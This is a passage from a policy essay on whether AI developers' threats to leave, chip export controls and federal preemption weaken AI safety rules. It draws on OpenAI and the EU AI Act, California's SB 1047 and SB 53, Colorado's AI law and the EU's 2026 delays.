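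Export controls alone serve that purpose poorly, because the same chips can train a superintelligent system or run a hospital's chatbot. The government would have to deny chips to whole countries, as S.4214 would, or make data centers report what their customers train. The November rule only partly takes the second approach, since it mainly covers who the customers are. A permanent ban is also the hardest kind of rule to enforce through chips, because the number of chips needed for a given capability falls every year.

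### Whether controls create their own competitors

The main objection to chip controls is that they push other countries to build supply chains that the United States can't control. There is good evidence for this in China. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of China's AI accelerator market in 2026, up from 45% a year earlier (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, 2026). Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, 2026). DeepSeek designed its V4 model to run well on Huawei's chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to it.

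Chinese chipmakers' share of the market can grow even as the total number of chips sold in China falls. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by about 83%. If that figure and its market-share forecast describe the same market, total chip sales in China will fall by about 8%, and the average chip will be weaker. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about Chinese factories and thinks they could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But those dies need memory, which is in much shorter supply.

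China would have wanted its own chips even without the controls. Its government was spending heavily on the industry years before 2022. In January 2026, the United States relaxed its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip from likely refusal to case-by-case review, but Nvidia didn't win back the Chinese market. Chinese regulators have told state-funded data centers to use only domestic chips, according to a Reuters report that Heffernan cites. The controls have probably sped up the move to domestic chips, because Chinese developers had little reason to work with worse chips and software while they could buy the best.

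The objection is therefore right about the direction of change but much weaker about its timing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, rules tied to chips should keep most of their effect on China until around 2030. They should stay effective for longer against a developer that leaves the United States for Europe or the Gulf, since Huawei can't even meet demand in China.

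The American government may give up this advantage before China develops its own alternatives. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China can also withhold inputs. In October 2025 it announced worldwide controls on rare earths, a group of metals that many high-technology products need. It suspended them after the United States agreed to suspend one of its own export rules for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2025). A future president could similarly trade away an AI safety rule that relied on chip exports.

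## How threats to leave weaken the rules themselves

A government can also soften or repeal a rule because it fears losing an industry. The rule then fails even though no developer has moved. Frontier AI development could stay where it is, within reach of the law, and the law could still require very little of developers.

### Why a threat can work when leaving would not pay

A threat to leave is credible if the people who hear it have good reason to think the company would carry it out. In the stay-or-leave model, that means the company would be better off moving once the rule took effect. With the invented figures used earlier, a company leaves only if a rule costs it more than $2.5 billion a year. If the rule costs $1.5 billion, the company will stay and comply.

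But lawmakers don't know the company's costs. The company can tell them that the rule would cost $3 billion, and they have few ways to check. They also can't see how much the company gains from being near other developers or how many of its researchers would refuse to move.

Even a small chance of departure can be enough to change their minds. Suppose that a state values a strict rule at $0.3 billion a year more than a mild one, and would lose $2 billion a year in taxes if the company left. If p is the probability that the strict rule drives the company out, and the mild rule would certainly keep it, the state does better with the mild rule when

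2p > 0.3(1 − p)

This is true for any p above about 13%, so the company only has to persuade lawmakers that there is a one-in-seven chance it means what it says. If Woodruff is right that developers can't leave the United States, a threat to leave is empty, but it could still sway members of Congress who disagree with him.

Threatening to leave costs a company little, so a company that would never move has the same reason to threaten as one that would. Lawmakers should therefore give more weight to actions that cost money, such as signing a lease in another state.

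### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

On May 24, 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company might have to stop operating in the EU. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*, quotes him as saying, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." His main objection was that the draft might classify models like GPT-4 as "high risk", which would bring stricter safety requirements.

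Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, replied that there was no point in attempting "blackmail", Malay Mail (2023) reported. Altman said two days after his first remarks that OpenAI had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

On June 14 the European Parliament approved a text that didn't treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk but gave a shorter list of duties to providers of foundation models, the Act's term at that stage for large general-purpose models. Parliament's committees had agreed on those duties on May 11, almost two weeks before Altman spoke (Inside Privacy, 2023), so the vote doesn't show that the threat worked. The legal news service Out-Law noted that foundation models would generally not count as high-risk under the committees' proposals.

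Ordinary lobbying is a better explanation. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI staff raised the high-risk question with officials in June 2022. That September the company sent them a seven-page paper opposing an amendment that could have put ChatGPT in the high-risk category, and the amendment didn't appear in Parliament's final text. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes.

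The most serious attempt to weaken the EU's AI Act came from governments. In November 2023, Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed that providers regulate themselves. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, suggests that Germany wanted to protect its own developer, Aleph Alpha, and that France was listening to Mistral, whose lobbying was led by a former minister close to President Macron. The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, but a government may still try to soften a rule to help companies it hopes will grow at home, even when no company threatens to leave.

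OpenAI stayed in Europe and expanded. In September 2023 it chose Dublin for its first EU office. According to the news site Sifted, Altman had been looking for a location on the same European tour during which he talked about leaving. The company later signed the EU's Code of Practice, and in November 2025 it announced a program with the Irish government to help small businesses use AI (OpenAI, 2025). The threat was never very credible, since leaving would have meant losing hundreds of millions of potential customers to Google, as The Decoder (2023) pointed out at the time.

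### California's SB 1047

Altman had threatened to stop selling in Europe. In California the next year, the warning was that companies would move their work elsewhere but keep selling to Californians, which would cost them far less than giving up the market.

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. For a first violation that caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, which is $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

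The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, publicized a forecast by the consulting firm Encina Advisors that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* adds that one AI-related sector had 111,259 employees at 3,496 establishments in 2023, and that they paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax.

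Those numbers measure how much California could have lost, but not how likely the loss was. Hardly any of the 3,496 establishments could have afforded to train a model that the bill covered. Opponents had a better argument about small companies that build on open-weight models, because the risk of penalties might have stopped large developers from releasing those models. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that the bill's restrictions on open-source development would harm innovation nationwide.

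OpenAI also told Wiener that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that this made no sense, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Moving to Austin would therefore have done little to help a company avoid the bill. Dario Amodei, whose company had asked for changes to the bill, said on a podcast that talk of moving headquarters was theater and a way to gain negotiating leverage. Elon Musk, who had announced that summer that he would move two companies to Texas over a different law, supported SB 1047.

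The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't account for whether a model was used in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on more evidence.

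Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation*, a 2025 article about competition between regulators, that technology companies used the race to innovate to pressure Newsom into vetoing the bill. Fear of losing the industry probably did matter to him. Earlier that month he had said publicly that he worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, and his veto message mentioned how many leading AI companies were in California. But the bill also had opponents who weren't threatening to leave, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Zoe Lofgren and researchers at several Californian universities. Nobody can say whether he would have signed it if no company had mentioned leaving.

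Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by Wiener that mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. It followed the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had set up, co-led by Li. Newsom's criticism of SB 1047's compute threshold has held up fairly well. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. But SB 53 uses the same threshold. No frontier developer has moved its research because of SB 53.

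### OpenAI's restructuring in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2025 it wanted to put a for-profit company at the center of its structure. Funding worth $19 billion depended on the change. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions asked California's attorney general to make sure the plan complied with the state's charity laws, and Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing it.

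The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state got in the way. OpenAI said it had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A leaked conversation can have the same effect as a threat on officials who read about it, even if it isn't quite one. Moving wouldn't have solved OpenAI's problem, because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation and Delaware's attorney general would have kept authority over it.

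OpenAI had made the main concession in May 2025, months before the report, when it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. In October both attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead, on conditions that included safeguards for the nonprofit's control and for safety decisions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had also committed to staying in the state. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company wouldn't threaten to leave if California sued it.

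There is no good evidence that the talk of leaving won OpenAI easier terms. But Bonta presented the promise to stay as something he had obtained for California, which suggests that he took the possibility of a move seriously. A company can get something in return for a promise to stay even if it never intended to leave.

### A model of competition between regulators

Lancieri and colleagues describe these contests as a three-step game. A government regulates what happens in its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity elsewhere while still serving that market. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule abroad.

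Lancieri and colleagues give Google Books as an example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defense, and showed the results to Europeans. Microsoft's attempt to keep data out of reach eventually failed. A court ruled that it didn't have to give American investigators emails stored in Europe, but in 2018 Congress passed a law that covers data held by American companies anywhere. Lancieri and colleagues think evasion is relatively rare, partly because companies expect governments to respond this way.

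The game changes when several governments are involved. A company can share its gains with a country that offers lax rules by creating well-paid jobs there, which gives that country a reason to keep its rules lax. The article's example is Ireland, which attracted American technology companies with low taxes and light regulation. The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much companies lose by making different products for different places.

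| Outcome | When it happens | Example | Likely effect of threats to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many local regimes | Adapting products is cheap, and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection | Strong, because companies can find laxer rules elsewhere |
| Harmonization | Conflicting rules cost more than a compromise | Merger control | Weak, because the rules elsewhere are similar |
| One jurisdiction imposes its rules | Companies prefer to sell one version that meets the strictest rule | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C | Weak against that jurisdiction, because companies want its customers |
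| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Control of online content | Mixed, because a government may accept the loss |

The last column is an inference from the model. The article predicts fragmentation for AI, with occasional bursts of cooperation among allies. In a 2025 summary of the article, Lancieri and colleagues say signs of this include President Trump's repeal of federal safety measures and a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years.

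Fragmentation describes relations between the United States and China well in late 2026. The United States restricts chip exports, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) finds that rules are also splitting between the EU and the United States. But the laws of California, New York and France overlap a great deal, so Anthropic can meet most of their requirements with different paperwork and doesn't have to train a separate model for each. "Many local regimes" therefore describes Western jurisdictions better, and a threat to leave is most useful in that outcome.

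### Federal attempts to override state laws

A higher level of government can also undo a rule. Since 2025, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to use preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject, against state AI laws. They have mostly argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down.

Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI rules. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed taking funding away from states that enforced such rules during the next ten years, and 99 senators voted to remove the provision, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025). *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI* (PYMNTS) reports that two attempts to attach preemption to unrelated bills had failed by March 2026.

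The administration has meanwhile acted without Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). States would still have been free to protect children, prevent fraud and decide where data centers go. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement saying that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

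None of these steps repealed a state law, but Colorado replaced its own before any court had ruled. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original, and the state had already postponed it once.

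In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The draft was in some ways stricter than SB 53, which doesn't require audits. But its main federal duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

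A later version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan is now rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws. The new Congress meets in January with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Those majorities make a broad freeze on state laws unlikely, but they are short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump.

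A federal law would also make some threats to leave much weaker. If the same rule applied in California and Texas, a developer would gain nothing from moving between them, and California could set stricter rules only if the federal law allowed it. Supporters of strong regulation therefore have good reason to want a federal minimum, but much less reason to want a freeze on state rules with nothing strict to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, objected at a December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If training efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would rise more than 200-fold in three years.

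### Delays to the EU's duties

The EU has weakened part of its AI Act by postponing it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems used in areas such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. The Omnibus didn't delay the duties for general-purpose models, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains, so frontier developers got little direct relief.

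For some systems, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption because the Act isn't retroactive. A hiring system put on the market before December 2027 may never have to comply unless the company changes it substantially. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes a member of the European Parliament who warned that the exemption gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early.

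The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that it wanted technical standards and guidelines to be ready before companies had to comply (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The lawyer Joerg Heidrich agrees that the original deadline was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of*). Industry pressure was also heavy. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups that found 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with nonprofits. The delay probably had both causes, and neither depended on a developer threatening to move.

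### Whether competition corrects bad rules

Some people would welcome much of this, because lawmakers can learn from companies' threats and departures that a rule is badly designed, and from a neighboring state's better rule how to fix it. Germany's long delay in allowing Hoechst to make human insulin looked worse because an American company was already selling it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave companies more time without fixing this. On that view, the EU has responded too little to competition.

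Competition doesn't always lower standards. New York copied much of SB 53 and chose a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy" and plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require developers to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers.

The argument works best when a jurisdiction bears both the costs and the benefits of its rule. A city with bad parking rules loses shoppers and learns from it. But the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe go mostly to people outside the place that makes the rule. California has about 12% of the American population. If a California rule prevented an expected $5 billion of harm a year, spread evenly across the country, Californians would get about $0.6 billion of the benefit. If the state expected to lose $1 billion in taxes because of the rule, it would be better off dropping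 it, although the country would be worse off.

When jurisdictions compete for AI developers, lawmakers get useful information about what a rule costs companies, but much less about the harm it prevents. Competition is a reasonable way to improve reporting forms and deadlines, but a poor way to decide how much risk of a catastrophe developers may take, because the jurisdictions competing for their taxes would bear only part of the damage.
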